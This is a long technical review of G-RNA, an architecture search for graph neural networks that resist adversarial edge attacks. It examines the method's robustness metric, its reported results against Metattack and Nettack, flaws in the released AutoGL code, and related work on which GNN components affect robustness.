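The search needs little compute because it relies on weights that have had little training. In AutoGL's general code for single-path search, one epoch is one update of one random path. If G-RNA's 1,000 epochs worked the same way, each of the seven coefficients in a layer received only about 143 updates, and almost none of the 270 million combinations were trained as a whole. The ranking problem described earlier could therefore affect how the search ranks architectures for stability as well as accuracy.

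A design has 16 choices, five in each layer and one for the layer aggregator. The mutation probability is 0.1, so if each choice mutates independently, a mutated design differs from its parent in at most 1.6 choices on average. The published algorithm carries only the children into the next round, so a good parent, even the best design so far, is lost unless a child happens to be identical to it. AutoGL's general version avoids this by storing every design it has scored.

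For Cora, the final design has two layers. The first deletes edges with the Jaccard filter and weights the remaining messages with what appears to be the Cos coefficient, an inner product of learned transformations of the two endpoints. The second has no mask of its own, so it reuses the first layer's filtered graph, and it gives all messages equal weight. Both layers sum their messages and send their output to an LSTM.

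The tuning in step 6 can improve a design without changing its architecture. The options include five layer widths, two learning rates, two optimisers and several levels of regularisation, for a total of 960 combinations. The final accuracy of a network found by the search therefore depends on this tuning as well as on its architecture.

### What the robustness metric measures

Let $f(A)_i$ be the class probabilities that a design predicts for node $i$, and let $A'_1, \dots, A'_T$ be the perturbed graphs. The metric is

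$$R \approx -\frac{1}{TN}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{KL}\big(f(A)_i\,\|\,f(A'_t)_i\big), \qquad D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_c p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose a model gives an account a probability of 0.9 for "honest" and 0.1 for "fraudulent", and a perturbation changes these to 0.7 and 0.3. The divergence is

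$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.7} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.3} \approx 0.226 - 0.110 = 0.116$$

If every node moved this far on every perturbed graph, $R$ would be −0.116.

The formula doesn't use true labels, so it can include nodes whose class is unknown, but it also treats a change that corrects a mistake as a loss of robustness. It also doesn't depend on whether the predicted class changes. In the example, the model still predicts "honest" after the perturbation. If another account's probabilities moved from (0.55, 0.45) to (0.45, 0.55), its predicted class would flip, but the divergence would be only 0.020.

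Lower confidence also improves the metric. Suppose a second model predicts the same classes as the first, but its scores before the softmax are half as large. In the first example, its probabilities would move from (0.75, 0.25) to about (0.60, 0.40), with a divergence of 0.047 instead of 0.116. The search would rank the second model higher, although any attack that changes one model's prediction also changes the other's.

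$R$ also reflects a different type of attack from the one Xie and colleagues use in their main tests. It compares a design's predictions on two graphs while the weights stay the same, as in an evasion attack. Those tests use Metattack as a poisoning attack, so the selected network trains on the altered graph. $R$ cannot directly measure the harm that Metattack does to the learned weights, since no candidate trains on a perturbed graph during the search.

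Xie and colleagues also define a version of the formula for attacks on node features, which replaces $A'$ with a perturbed feature matrix $X'$, but they left testing it to future work. Good results are far from certain, because the structure masks remove edges but do not repair features. An attacker who can edit features could also make dissimilar nodes look alike and so get false edges past the Jaccard filter.

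### Choosing λ

The constant $\lambda$ sets how much changes in predictions count relative to accuracy in a design's score. With accuracy measured from 0 to 1 and $\lambda=0.05$, an $R$ of −0.116 lowers the score by 0.0058. Losing 0.6 percentage points of accuracy, or one or two of the roughly 270 validation nodes in Cora, would have the same effect. The penalty is 0.1 points at $\lambda=0.01$ and 5.8 points at $\lambda=0.5$.

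Xie and colleagues compared these three values on Cora. With 0.01, the selected network was accurate on the clean graph but lost accuracy quickly under attack. With 0.5, it was inaccurate on the clean graph but stable even under heavy attack. They found that values between 0.03 and 0.3 usually worked well, and chose 0.05 for Cora and PubMed and 0.1 for CiteSeer.

They chose $\lambda$ by grid search, trying several values and keeping the best, but they do not state how they compared them. Clean validation accuracy alone would tend to favour a small $\lambda$. If they used accuracy on attacked graphs, the search did depend on knowledge of the attack. The owner of a new graph would have to decide how much clean accuracy to give up for protection against an attack that may never happen.

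### Stability without usefulness

A model that gives every node the same probabilities has $R=0$, the highest possible value, but is useless. The search space includes such models. If none of the three layers has a skip connection, no information about the nodes reaches the final classifier, so its output is the same for every node. One in eight of the 270 million combinations has no skip connection. The low accuracy of these models should keep the search from selecting them.

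A baseline that ignores the graph's structure also has $R=0$ when only edges change, and it can be reasonably accurate. In Kipf and Welling's results on PubMed, for instance, such a baseline was only 7.6 points behind a GCN. At $\lambda=0.05$, it would beat the GCN only if the GCN's predictions had an average divergence above 1.52. A confident reversal from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9) has a divergence of 1.76, so almost every node would have to reverse. At $\lambda=0.5$, an average above 0.152 would be enough, which is not much more than in the first example.

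No option in G-RNA's search space ignores neighbours completely. A layer with the SAGE function could come close, because it has separate weights for neighbours that training could make small. A large $\lambda$ would favour designs that rely little on neighbours, which may be one reason the network found with $\lambda=0.5$ was stable but inaccurate. Relying less on edges can be the right choice when many of them are false, but an ordinary classifier that ignores edges could give the same protection without any search.

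### Random changes and deliberate attacks

Xie and colleagues call the method that perturbs the graphs in step 2 an attack proxy. It can be any attack, including DICE, Nettack or Metattack, but they used random changes because these are simple and require no knowledge of the attacker. Random changes also reduce the risk of tailoring the defence to one attack, a weakness of many hand-made defences. If the perturbed graphs came from Nettack, the search might select a defence against the particular changes Nettack makes. Someone with prior knowledge of the attack could still use a more suitable proxy.

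Random changes are a mild test, however, because they are spread as thinly as DICE's. On Cora, changing 5% of the edges means 271 flips. AutoGL's code flips random pairs of nodes, and if every pair is equally likely, nearly all the flips add links. About 82% of nodes then get no new link. Only about one random graph in seven would contain any node with four new links, the number that changed a node's classification in the earlier averaging example, and those links would not necessarily push the node toward the wrong class.

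A real attacker would look for the edges that most damage this particular model. $R$ averages the divergence over random graphs, while a worst-case measure would take the largest divergence over all graphs in $\Phi(A)$, the set of graphs within the budget. The average can be close to zero even if one graph in that set causes many errors, because the random sample is very unlikely to include that graph.

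An average can still be a meaningful measure of robustness. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) defines a measure called expected robustness, relates it to the usual definition of adversarial robustness, and derives an upper bound on it for GCNs under changes to node features. The bound led to a modified GCN whose weight matrices are close to orthonormal. Xie and colleagues do not give a comparable theorem for $R$, so the case for using $R$ rests on experiments.

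A stronger proxy such as Metattack would need to run only once, on a GCN surrogate, because all candidates share the same perturbed graphs. The search would then measure each candidate's resistance to a transfer attack. To find each candidate's own weaknesses, the search would have to attack every candidate separately, as Guo and colleagues did for image networks, which would be slower but closer to a worst case.

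Researchers working on images have tried other measures of robustness. According to *HERCULES* (2026), a survey of architecture search, RNAS compares a network's outputs on natural and adversarial images, which makes it the closest to G-RNA. ADVRUSH penalises sharp curvature in the loss, RACL estimates an upper limit on how fast the output can change, and REASON uses the CLEVER score, which does not depend on any particular attack. Curvature describes the effect of small continuous changes, so a graph search would have to allow fractional edges, as projected gradient descent does, to use it against edge attacks, and the result might not hold for whole edges.

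### The check on 300 architectures

To find out whether $R$ predicts robustness, Xie and colleagues drew 300 architectures at random from the search space. They calculated $R$ for each architecture and measured how much accuracy it lost on Cora after Metattack changed 5% of the edges. They then grouped the architectures by $R$. The average loss was as high as 10% in groups with low $R$ and about 3.5% in groups with high $R$.

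This is the best evidence for using random changes as a proxy for attacks. If $R$ came from random graphs here, as it did in the search, then stability under random changes predicted at least part of the damage from a deliberate attack. The accuracy loss presumably also includes the effect of retraining on the attacked graph, which $R$ does not measure. Stability under random changes and under attack are plausibly related, since a design that gives dissimilar neighbours little weight should cope better with both random links and links added by an attacker.

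But the averages do not show how well $R$ ranks individual designs. A group with a low average loss can still contain fragile ones. The search selects the top ten of 50 candidates in every round, so $R$ must rank the good candidates reliably. Xie and colleagues report a negative correlation between $R$ and accuracy loss but do not give its size. They also seem to have trained the 300 architectures separately, for 200 epochs each. If they used those weights to calculate $R$, the check did not test whether the supernet's shared weights give the same ranking.

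Part of the relationship could come from designs that learned little. A network that gives nearly the same prediction for every node has an $R$ close to zero, and it also loses almost no accuracy under attack because its accuracy was already low. Comparing only designs with similar clean accuracy would rule out this explanation.

The check also used only one dataset and one attack, with the same budget as the random graphs. Metattack computes its changes on a GCN without adapting them to each design. A correlation under those conditions supports using $R$ against similar attacks, but an attacker who knows the chosen design may exploit weaknesses that neither random changes nor Metattack reveals.

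### A clean graph to start from

G-RNA needs a clean graph to train the supernet, measure validation accuracy and calculate $R$. The experiments ran the search on the clean graph and then trained the selected design on the poisoned one. A victim of poisoning may have only the poisoned graph. *Self-Guided Robust Graph Structure Refinement* (Yoon et al., 2024) criticises other defences for assuming that an external clean graph is available, and the objection also applies to G-RNA's search.

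The assumption could be reasonable for a payment company that has carefully checked last year's transactions. It could search on the graph of those transactions and train the resulting architecture on this year's graph. If both graphs contain the same accounts and payments, the company could keep the clean copy instead, as in Gosch and colleagues' trivial defence. The search is most useful when the clean graph resembles the new one but cannot replace it, which is harder than working with clean and poisoned versions of the same graph, such as Cora.

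If the search runs on a poisoned graph instead, $R$ compares predictions on that graph with predictions after further random changes, so it does not measure the effect of the poisoning itself. A model that the attacker has already misled gets a high value if it keeps making the same mistakes. Validation accuracy can offset this only if the validation labels are correct and the attack affects the validation nodes.

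One possible remedy is to run the search on a trustworthy part of the poisoned graph. SG-GSR, a defence by In and colleagues, extracts a clean subgraph from the attacked graph. The subgraph loses structural information and has unbalanced node degrees, and they had to deal with both. A search on such a subgraph would have the same problems, and it would also need to tell clean edges from false ones before it had found a defence.

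### The released version

AutoGL's implementation of G-RNA differs from the published method. AutoGL's *Graph Robustness* tutorial describes it as the code realisation of G-RNA, but the default search space covers only two-layer designs. Each layer has one of four masks and one of two message-passing operations, and the whole design uses one of five activation functions. This gives $(4 \times 2)^2 \times 5 = 320$ designs, few enough to train every one separately. There is no choice of layer aggregator, and graph powering is off by default. Xie and colleagues must have used a different version for their experiments, since this space does not contain the designs they report.

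The GNNGuard mask in this code also keeps the edges it is supposed to prune. It sets similarities below 0.1 to zero, normalises the rest, and then takes the exponential of each value to get the edge's weight. An edge with a similarity of zero therefore gets a weight of $e^0=1$ and still passes messages, though with less influence than an edge with the maximum weight of about 2.7.

The scoring code has a more serious problem. It draws ten new random graphs for every candidate and adds $\lambda$ times the cross-entropy between the clean and perturbed predictions to the accuracy. Cross-entropy is positive and grows as the perturbed predictions move away from the clean ones, whereas $R$ should become more negative. According to AutoGL's reference pages, the search maximises the score by default. Unless another part of the library reverses the sign, it rewards designs for being sensitive to perturbations.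 The effect is small at the default $\lambda$ of 0.05, because the code also averages over classes. On Cora, which has seven classes, a cross-entropy of one per node adds only about 0.7 percentage points to the score. Raising $\lambda$ to get a more robust network would make the error worse.

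## How much robustness did the search gain?

In their main experiment, Xie and colleagues used Metattack to change up to 25% of the edges in Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed. They trained on a random 10% of the nodes, validated on another 10% and tested on the rest. They used G-RNA to select an architecture on the clean graph, then trained the selected network and its competitors on the poisoned one. The table gives the average accuracy over ten runs with 25% of the edges changed.

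| Model | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, no defence | 43.83% | 40.47% | 73.68% |
| GraphNAS | 31.96% | 36.90% | 68.05% |
| GASSO | 46.05% | 36.84% | 83.25% |
| GCN with Jaccard filtering | 56.14% | 45.78% | 76.86% |
| Pro-GNN | 48.98% | 55.73% | too slow to run |
| G-RNA without the robustness metric | 41.20% | 43.76% | 73.60% |
| G-RNA | 67.23% | 61.33% | 85.82% |

G-RNA was the most robust model on all three graphs, and its accuracy on clean data stayed close to that of a GCN. Its clean accuracy was 0.5 points lower on Cora, one point lower on CiteSeer and 1.1 points higher on PubMed.

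### The advertised margin

Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that G-RNA beats hand-designed robust GNNs and ordinary graph searches by 12.1% to 23.4%. Their results section shows that these figures are G-RNA's margins over the undefended GCN, which are 23.4 percentage points on Cora, 20.9 on CiteSeer and 12.1 on PubMed. G-RNA beats the best competitor on each graph by 11.1, 5.6 and 2.6 points, respectively.

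The margin was often smaller under lighter attacks. On Cora, it was about one point at budgets of 5% and 10%, and seven points at 20%. On CiteSeer, G-RNA scored 62.58% at a 20% budget and Pro-GNN scored 62.46%. On PubMed, however, G-RNA led by about three to four points at every budget below 25%. A 25% budget on Cora means about 1,357 changes in a graph of 2,708 nodes, so the largest gains came under an attack that few real attackers could carry out unnoticed.

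G-RNA's lead also depends on how well its competitors did, and Pro-GNN's result on Cora looks suspiciously low. In the tests by Wang and colleagues described earlier, Pro-GNN reached 69.7% under Metattack at the same budget, which is higher than G-RNA's 67.23%. The GCN did only slightly better there than in Xie and colleagues' table (47.5% against 43.83%), so an easier attack cannot explain much of the difference. Xie and colleagues say that their figures for Pro-GNN differ from the original ones because of the data split and the choice of whether to keep only the largest connected part of the graph. That may be right, but Pro-GNN gained 22 points over a GCN in Wang and colleagues' tests and only five in Xie and colleagues'. If the first figure is closer to what Pro-GNN can do, G-RNA's lead on Cora mostly disappears.

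Jaccard filtering, the best baseline on Cora, is not a very demanding one either. In *GSLB* (2023), a benchmark of methods that learn a cleaner graph, as Pro-GNN does, most methods resisted edge attacks better than Jaccard filtering on Cora, CiteSeer and PolBlogs, at budgets of up to 20%. Xie and colleagues' comparison omits two that did especially well, STABLE and SUBLIME. It also omits GNNGuard, low-rank approximation and graph powering, although the search space contains all three.

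### What the metric contributed

To test whether the robustness metric $R$ was necessary, Xie and colleagues removed it and searched the same space using validation accuracy alone. The resulting networks were about as fragile as a GCN. At the 25% budget, they were 2.6 points worse than a GCN on Cora, 3.3 points better on CiteSeer and level with it on PubMed. Adding $R$ to the search raised accuracy by 26.0 points on Cora, 17.6 on CiteSeer and 12.2 on PubMed.

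This is the strongest result in the paper. It shows that a search space containing many defences does not produce a robust network by itself. It also answers some of the doubts about $R$, because using it to guide the search produced much better designs against this attack, even if it is a flawed measure of worst-case robustness.

It is less clear how $R$ helped the search. The networks found without $R$ did worse than a GCN with Jaccard filtering on every graph, by 15 points on Cora. This suggests that they did not use the filter, at least on Cora, although Xie and colleagues do not list these architectures. If so, $R$ may have helped mainly by leading the search to select the filter.

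### The architectures it selected

Xie and colleagues list the architectures that G-RNA selected for five graphs. One of these, Amazon Photo, is a network of 7,650 products in which edges join products that customers buy together.

| Graph | Layers | Structure masks | Message weights | Combine functions | Layer aggregator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2 | Jaccard, none | Cos, Identity | Identity, Identity | LSTM |
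| CiteSeer | 3 | Jaccard, GNNGuard, powering | Gene-Linear, GAT, Identity | Identity, GIN, Identity | Concatenation |
| PubMed | 1 | Jaccard | Identity | SAGE | LSTM |
| ogbn-arxiv | 2 | Jaccard, none | GAT, GAT-Sym | GIN, GIN | Concatenation |
| Amazon Photo | 3 | Jaccard, none, none | Linear, Identity, GAT-Sym | GIN, GIN, Identity | Concatenation |

All five networks found by the search begin with Jaccard filtering. If the search had picked each network's first mask at random from its five options, the chance of this would be one in 3,125. Only the CiteSeer network combines several defences. The other four use only the Jaccard filter, which dates from 2019, followed by layers with no mask.

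This preference probably arises because almost all of the random changes used to compute $R$ are added links. Two papers picked at random often have no vocabulary words in common, and the filter deletes links between such papers before the network can use them. The predictions then change less, and $R$ improves. The filter would therefore score well on $R$ regardless of which attack the network later faced.

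On every graph, the search's first and most important choice was to put a Jaccard filter in front of the network, even on ogbn-arxiv, whose real-valued features do not fit the usual Jaccard formula. A company could have added the same filter without any search. The argument for searching was that different graphs need different defences, but only the later layers vary much from graph to graph.

### How much of the gain is the filter?

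The GCN with Jaccard filtering allows a rough division of the gain at the 25% budget, in percentage points:

| Step | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a GCN to a GCN with Jaccard filtering | 12.3 | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| From there to G-RNA | 11.1 | 15.6 | 9.0 |

By this measure, the filter alone provides just over half the gain on Cora and about a quarter on the other two. The rest is substantial, but it is not all due to architecture, because Xie and colleagues tuned G-RNA more than the other models. They tried 960 combinations of settings for G-RNA's final designs, but trained the plain GCN with one learning rate and otherwise kept the original paper's settings. For Jaccard filtering, they tuned only the threshold, trying five values. They also do not state whether they tuned G-RNA on the clean graph or the poisoned one. Tuning on the poisoned graph would have given it a further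 advantage.

The choice of attack may also have helped G-RNA. Metattack computes its changes on a surrogate GCN. The GCN with Jaccard filtering still uses a GCN's degree-based message weights, but none of the five selected architectures does, so some of G-RNA's advantage may come from being unlike the surrogate. This can't be the whole explanation, because an undefended GAT, which also weights messages differently from a GCN, reached only 42.40% on Cora.

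### Targeted attacks

Xie and colleagues also used Nettack to attack 40 correctly classified nodes in each graph, with the usual mix of high-margin, low-margin and randomly chosen nodes. The table shows how many each model still classified correctly after the attack.

| Graph | GCN | Jaccard filtering | Best other competitor | G-RNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 16.75% | 46.25% | 50.00% (Pro-GNN) | 51.25% |
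| CiteSeer | 14.75% | 22.00% | 45.00% (Pro-GNN) | 60.00% |
| PubMed | 12.50% | 1.50% | 23.25% (GAT-JK) | 59.75% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 5.00% | 0.50% | 6.75% (GAT-JK) | 22.50% |
| Amazon Photo | 12.50% | 9.00% | 28.50% (GAT-JK) | 32.50% |

GAT-JK is a GAT with skip connections to the end of the network. Pro-GNN was too slow for the last three graphs. G-RNA leads Pro-GNN by half a node out of 40 on Cora, but by a large margin on CiteSeer and PubMed.

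The PubMed row is the best evidence that G-RNA found something besides the filter. Both G-RNA and the filtered GCN delete edges between dissimilar nodes, but G-RNA kept 59.75% of its targets while the filtered GCN kept almost none. G-RNA's network for PubMed has a single layer, takes the maximum over neighbours and uses the SAGE function. It can rely more on the target's own features, and it receives nothing from nodes two steps away. Either difference could explain the result. Xie and colleagues did not test them separately on PubMed, so nobody knows which one mattered or whether tuning contributed.

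The ogbn-arxiv result comes from a reduced graph with 50,802 nodes and 108,554 edges, which is 30% of the nodes and 9% of the edges in the standard version. The result is weak evidence of how G-RNA would perform on the full graph, where the search would also need far more memory.

### Would it be better to ignore the edges?

Xie and colleagues also compared several models with a two-layer MLP, which ignores the graph's edges, and plotted the results for two datasets under Metattack. Only G-RNA stayed above this baseline at every attack budget. Jaccard filtering stayed above it under light attacks but not under heavy ones. This comparison is more informative than one with a GCN for deciding whether to use a graph that may be poisoned, because it shows that the edges still helped G-RNA.

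Xie and colleagues do not give the baseline's accuracy in their table. On Cora, Kipf and Welling's MLP reached 55.1% with 140 labelled nodes. Xie and colleagues trained on about 270, so their baseline should be somewhat better, and G-RNA's lead over it at the 25% budget is probably less than 12 points. This comparison is not much use on PubMed, where Kipf and Welling used 60 labels and Xie and colleagues used nearly 2,000.

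There is no such comparison with an MLP for Nettack, and G-RNA might well lose it. Under Nettack on ogbn-arxiv, G-RNA classified 22.50% of the targeted nodes correctly, whereas an MLP reaches 55.5% on the test nodes of the full graph. The graphs and the nodes differ, so the gap is only indicative. But if Nettack changes only edges, which an MLP ignores, the MLP would score below 22.50% only if it were very poor at classifying these particular nodes even without an attack.

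### A graph without homophily

Xie and colleagues also tested G-RNA on Wisconsin, a heterophilous graph with 251 nodes and 499 edges. Metattack changed 5% of the edges, or about 25.

| Model | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 50.55% | 48.95% |
| GAT | 52.40% | 52.10% |
| GCN with Jaccard filtering | 53.60% | 52.15% |
| Pro-GNN | 51.05% | 48.20% |
| GraphNAS | 58.10% | 57.60% |
| G-RNA | 60.50% | 59.25% |

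G-RNA was the most accurate model both before and after the attack, which Xie and colleagues take as a sign that it works without homophily. But it had nearly all of this advantage before the attack. It then lost 1.25 points, while GraphNAS, whose search does not optimize for robustness, lost 0.5. The attack was so mild that no model lost more than three points, and the standard deviations for both searches were almost that large, so the experiment provides very little evidence about robustness on heterophilous graphs. A stronger attack and a baseline that ignores edges would have made it more useful, because the edges of a heterophilous graph may reduce accuracy more than they improve it.

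### Was it worth the cost?

G-RNA took 2.23 hours on Cora using one graphics card with 16 GB of memory, about ten times as long as Pro-GNN. But unlike Pro-GNN, G-RNA could handle PubMed.

Defences that need no search can also produce large gains. Ai and colleagues argue that robust GNNs have become complex and hard to tune, and their own method changes only the order of training. With 20% of Cora's edges changed by Metattack, it added 16.9 points to a GCN's accuracy. G-RNA added 22.0 points at the same budget, but from a much lower starting point (48.56% against 64.2%), which left more room for improvement. The two experiments are too different to show which method is better, but they suggest that much of the benefit of a search may be available for a small fraction of the effort.

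### The missing controls

The most important missing control is a random search of the same space, with the same selection metric and final tuning. Random search matched more elaborate methods in Nunes and Pappa's experiments, which is a good reason to ask whether the evolutionary algorithm contributed anything here.

Xie and colleagues trained 300 random architectures to check $R$. After Metattack changed 5% of Cora's edges, those with high $R$ lost about 3.5% of accuracy on average. At the same budget, G-RNA's final network lost 3.4 points and a GCN lost 6.3. So the searched network may have been no more stable than a typical random design with high $R$, although it may have been more accurate to begin with. Xie and colleagues give no such figures for the 25% budget, where G-RNA had its largest lead on Cora.

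Two further experiments would separate the filter's effect from that of the rest of the architecture. One would fix Jaccard filtering in the first layer and search the remaining choices for accuracy alone. The other would remove the filter from each selected architecture and retrain the network. Repeating the whole search would also help. The paper lists one architecture per graph, so the ten runs apparently repeated only the final training, and their standard deviations do not show whether a second search would find an equally robust network.

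### Replications and successors

No one seems to have independently replicated these results. AutoGL's tutorial contains code for testing a searched network under Metattack but reports no accuracies. The example sets the attack budget to 5% of the edges, but the next line resets it to a single change, so the code as written only tests the network against the addition or removal of one edge.

Later comparisons of defences have not filled the gap. *Graph Adversarial Diffusion Convolution* (2024) tests its method against ten earlier defences under Metattack, but not against G-RNA. G-RNA's need for a clean graph may be one obstacle. Ngo and colleagues left defences based on robust training out of their 2026 benchmark because these require the clean graph, a rule that would also have excluded G-RNA.

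There also seems to be no later search for GNNs that resist deliberate attacks. Graph searches such as *NodeNAS* have turned to changes in the data that no adversary causes. Robust search has continued for images, where the amount of computation is a central concern. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) object in *TRNAS* that existing methods must repeatedly train many networks to evaluate their robustness, and they instead use a score that requires no training. A similar score for graphs could remove the need to train G-RNA's supernet. Researchers could then repeat the search many times with little computation to find out how much its results depend on chance.

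## Which parts of an architecture affect robustness?

A search can reliably find robust architectures only if some components resist attacks for reasons that also hold on other graphs and against other attackers. Xie and colleagues looked for such components in the 300 random architectures they had used to check the robustness metric. They trained all 300 with the same settings and compared how much accuracy each lost under the 5% Metattack on Cora.

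| Component | Effect on Cora |
|---|---|
| Structure mask | Filtering reduces the loss but costs some clean accuracy; Jaccard filtering helps most |
| Correlation coefficient | Designs with the GCN's degree-based weights lose most |
| Neighbour aggregator | Sum is accurate and fairly robust; maximum gives some robust designs |
| Combine function | Designs with GIN or SAGE lose less than those with neither |
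| Skip connection | Improves both clean accuracy and robustness |
| Layer aggregator | Little difference, with LSTM slightly ahead |
| Depth | Deeper networks lose more |

The first four rows describe choices in the first layer only. Because the designs were random, each effect is an average over many settings of the other components. But the sample is too small to show how components work together. For example, each of the 35 pairings of a mask with a correlation coefficient occurs in only about nine designs.

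The earlier averaging example suggests a plausible explanation for the combine function result. In that example, a node with a score of +1 and two agreeing neighbours changed class at the fourth hostile link. Suppose the layer then adds the node's own score to the average, as a simplified GIN layer with mean aggregation would. The average includes the node itself, so it stays above −1, and the total stays positive however many hostile links the attacker adds. The drawback is that neighbours can no longer correct a node whose own score has the wrong sign.

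A similar argument may explain why only some designs that aggregate with the maximum were robust. If scores are +1 or −1, a node at +1 keeps its maximum no matter how many neighbours at −1 are added, but a single link to a neighbour at +1 changes the maximum of a node at −1.

The benefit of skip connections is probably real, because the comparison was biased against them. One in eight designs has no skip connection and gives every node the same output. These designs look robust because they have almost no accuracy to lose. Unless Xie and colleagues excluded them, they made networks without skip connections look more robust than they are.

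### Was the attack made for the GCN?

Xie and colleagues suggest that the degree-based weights may have done badly because Metattack computes its changes on a two-layer GCN. But the weights also have an inherent weakness, since they give more influence to neighbours with few links. Separating the two explanations would require repeating the attack with a surrogate for each of the seven coefficients and checking whether the GCN's weights still lost the most.

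The closest available test comes from the 2024 study by Wu and colleagues that called research on the causes of vulnerability fragmented. They computed Metattack on several GNNs in turn, applied each set of changes to the other models, and calculated

$$\text{ATR} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{transfer}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{specific}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{specific}}}$$

Here $\text{Acc}_{\text{transfer}}$ and $\text{Acc}_{\text{specific}}$ are a model's accuracy under an attack computed on another model and on the model itself, respectively. A low ratio means the transferred attack does about as much damage as one computed on the model itself. The GCN had low ratios, while GAT, which learns its edge weights, and APPNP, described below, had high ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that attacks from other models easily mislead a GCN, which would mean the choice of surrogate is not the whole explanation.

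The ratio is a poor measure of robustness, though, because it also depends on the model's accuracy under its own attack. Suppose two models are both 72% accurate under a transferred attack, but 70% and 60% accurate under their own attacks. Their ratios are 0.03 and 0.20, so the first model looks weaker by this measure even though it did better against its own attack. So the surrogate may still account for much of the GCN's poor result.

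### Comparing complete models

Wu and colleagues compared eight standard GNNs, including APPNP and AirGNN, on Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed and Amazon Photo under Metattack, Nettack and random changes. All the attacks were poisoning attacks, and the results are averages over ten runs. APPNP first makes a prediction for each node from that node's own features, then spreads the predictions along the edges, mixing some of the original prediction back in at every step. AirGNN works similarly but adapts how much of the node's own features it keeps.

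The table shows accuracy after Metattack changed 10% of the edges, with the loss from the clean graph in brackets, in percentage points.

| Model | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | Amazon Photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 64.6% (9.0) | 55.4% (11.7) | 73.3% (4.9) | 60.9% (26.1) |
| GAT | 64.7% (10.8) | 58.8% (8.4) | 73.5% (5.0) | 70.5% (21.2) |
| APPNP | 66.0% (10.2) | 58.9% (9.6) | 76.5% (2.8) | 80.2% (11.9) |
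| AirGNN | 67.6% (8.9) | 61.3% (8.5) | 76.4% (3.3) | 69.6% (17.9) |
| GraphSAGE | 60.3% (5.9) | 56.2% (8.6) | 68.9% (8.8) | 48.8% (16.3) |
| GIN | 60.5% (9.7) | 50.5% (13.2) | 74.4% (2.9) | 27.4% (2.2) |

Their guidelines recommend diffusion models such as APPNP and AirGNN, describe GraphSAGE and GIN as highly vulnerable, and call GCN and two related models inconsistent. The advice about GraphSAGE and GIN seems to contradict Xie and colleagues, who found that the corresponding combine functions made networks more robust.

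Much of the disagreement over GraphSAGE comes from the choice of measure. Wu and colleagues rank models by the accuracy that remains after an attack, whereas Xie and colleagues use the accuracy lost. GraphSAGE lost less than a GCN on every graph except PubMed, but it started from a lower accuracy. The disagreement over GIN is real on Cora and CiteSeer, where GIN lost more accuracy than a GCN. GIN's small loss on Amazon Photo is weak evidence of robustness, because its accuracy was only 29.6% before the attack.

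The success of the diffusion models fits Xie and colleagues' advice to treat a node's own features separately. In a GCN, each added link reduces the weight on the node's own features. In APPNP, a fixed share returns to the node's original prediction, so extra links cannot reduce it. Wu and colleagues instead attribute the models' success to diffusion preserving information about the whole graph. They compared complete models, which differ in several components at once, so we cannot tell from their results which explanation is right.

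Some of their results are also hard to explain by architecture. GraphSAGE was 66.2% accurate on the clean Cora graph but 72.3% accurate after random changes to 5% of the edges. Under Nettack on PubMed, with two changes per target, GCN, AirGNN and GIN classified 28 to 30% of targets correctly, while the other five models classified 74 to 78%. The more accurate group includes SGC, a GCN without its inner nonlinearity, which should be among the easiest models to attack because it has the same form as Nettack's surrogate. Different target nodes or training settings could have produced the gap between the two groups.

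Several of the other guidelines describe robust models without explaining how to build them. Wu and colleagues advise designers to look for stable hidden representations and large gaps between class scores. But doubling all of a model's final scores doubles the gaps without making any prediction harder to change. Wu and colleagues also found that an attack changed only a small share of a GCN's weights. They suggest finding and repairing the affected weights, but did not test whether this improves accuracy.

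### Depth and training data

Xie and colleagues found that deeper networks were more fragile, but Wu and colleagues recommend them when there is enough training data. With training data fixed at 10% of Cora, Wu and colleagues compared GCNs with two, three and four layers under a 5% Metattack. Accuracy rose from two layers to three, then fell at four. When they increased the training data along with the depth, accuracy kept rising on all four graphs.

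The second experiment cannot show that depth helps, because more training data also improved networks of the same depth. The first experiment's results match those of Xie and colleagues for networks deeper than the best depth, but the attack may have affected the results of both studies. In Wu and colleagues' transfer tests, attacks computed on a shallow GCN worked well against deeper ones, sometimes better than attacks computed on the deeper networks themselves. Metattack's usual two-layer surrogate could therefore make deep networks look especially weak.

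Wu and colleagues also recommend training on graphs with some irregular links, which is advice about data rather than architecture. They generated graphs in which a share $\mu$ of each node's links led to other communities, and a GCN resisted attack best at $\mu=0.06$. However, its accuracy at that value was 61% after two Nettack changes per target and 93% after four. More changes should not make the attack so much weaker, so the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

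### How far a changed feature can move the output

A comparison of accuracies depends on the attacks used. Mathematical bounds avoid this problem by limiting the effect of every change of a given size. Take a single GCN layer, $H=\sigma(\hat{A}XW)$, and let an attacker move each node's feature vector by at most a distance $\epsilon$. Common choices of $\sigma$, such as ReLU, never increase the distance between two inputs. For node $u$ this gives

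$$\|h_u-h'_u\| \le \Big\|\sum_v \hat{A}_{uv}(x_v-x'_v)W\Big\| \le \|W\|\sum_v \hat{A}_{uv}\|x_v-x'_v\| \le \|W\|\,\epsilon\sum_v \hat{A}_{uv}$$

The norm $\|W\|$ is the largest singular value of $W$, which is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. The second step uses this bound and the fact that a sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths.

In the first GCN example, the weights for the account with two links are 1/3 for itself, 0.41 for one neighbour and 1/6 for the other, or 0.91 in total. If $\epsilon=0.1$, its representation can move by at most 0.27 when $\|W\|=3$ and 0.09 when $\|W\|=1$.

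With $L$ layers, the same argument gives

$$\|h_u^{(L)}-h'^{(L)}_u\| \le \epsilon\,\hat{w}_u\prod_{l=1}^{L}\|W^{(l)}\|$$

where $\hat{w}_u$ adds up the weights of all the paths by which features reach $u$. If every weight matrix has a norm of 2, the product is 4 for two layers and 16 for four. This is one way in which depth could make a network more sensitive, though the bound is only an upper limit and a real attack may do much less.

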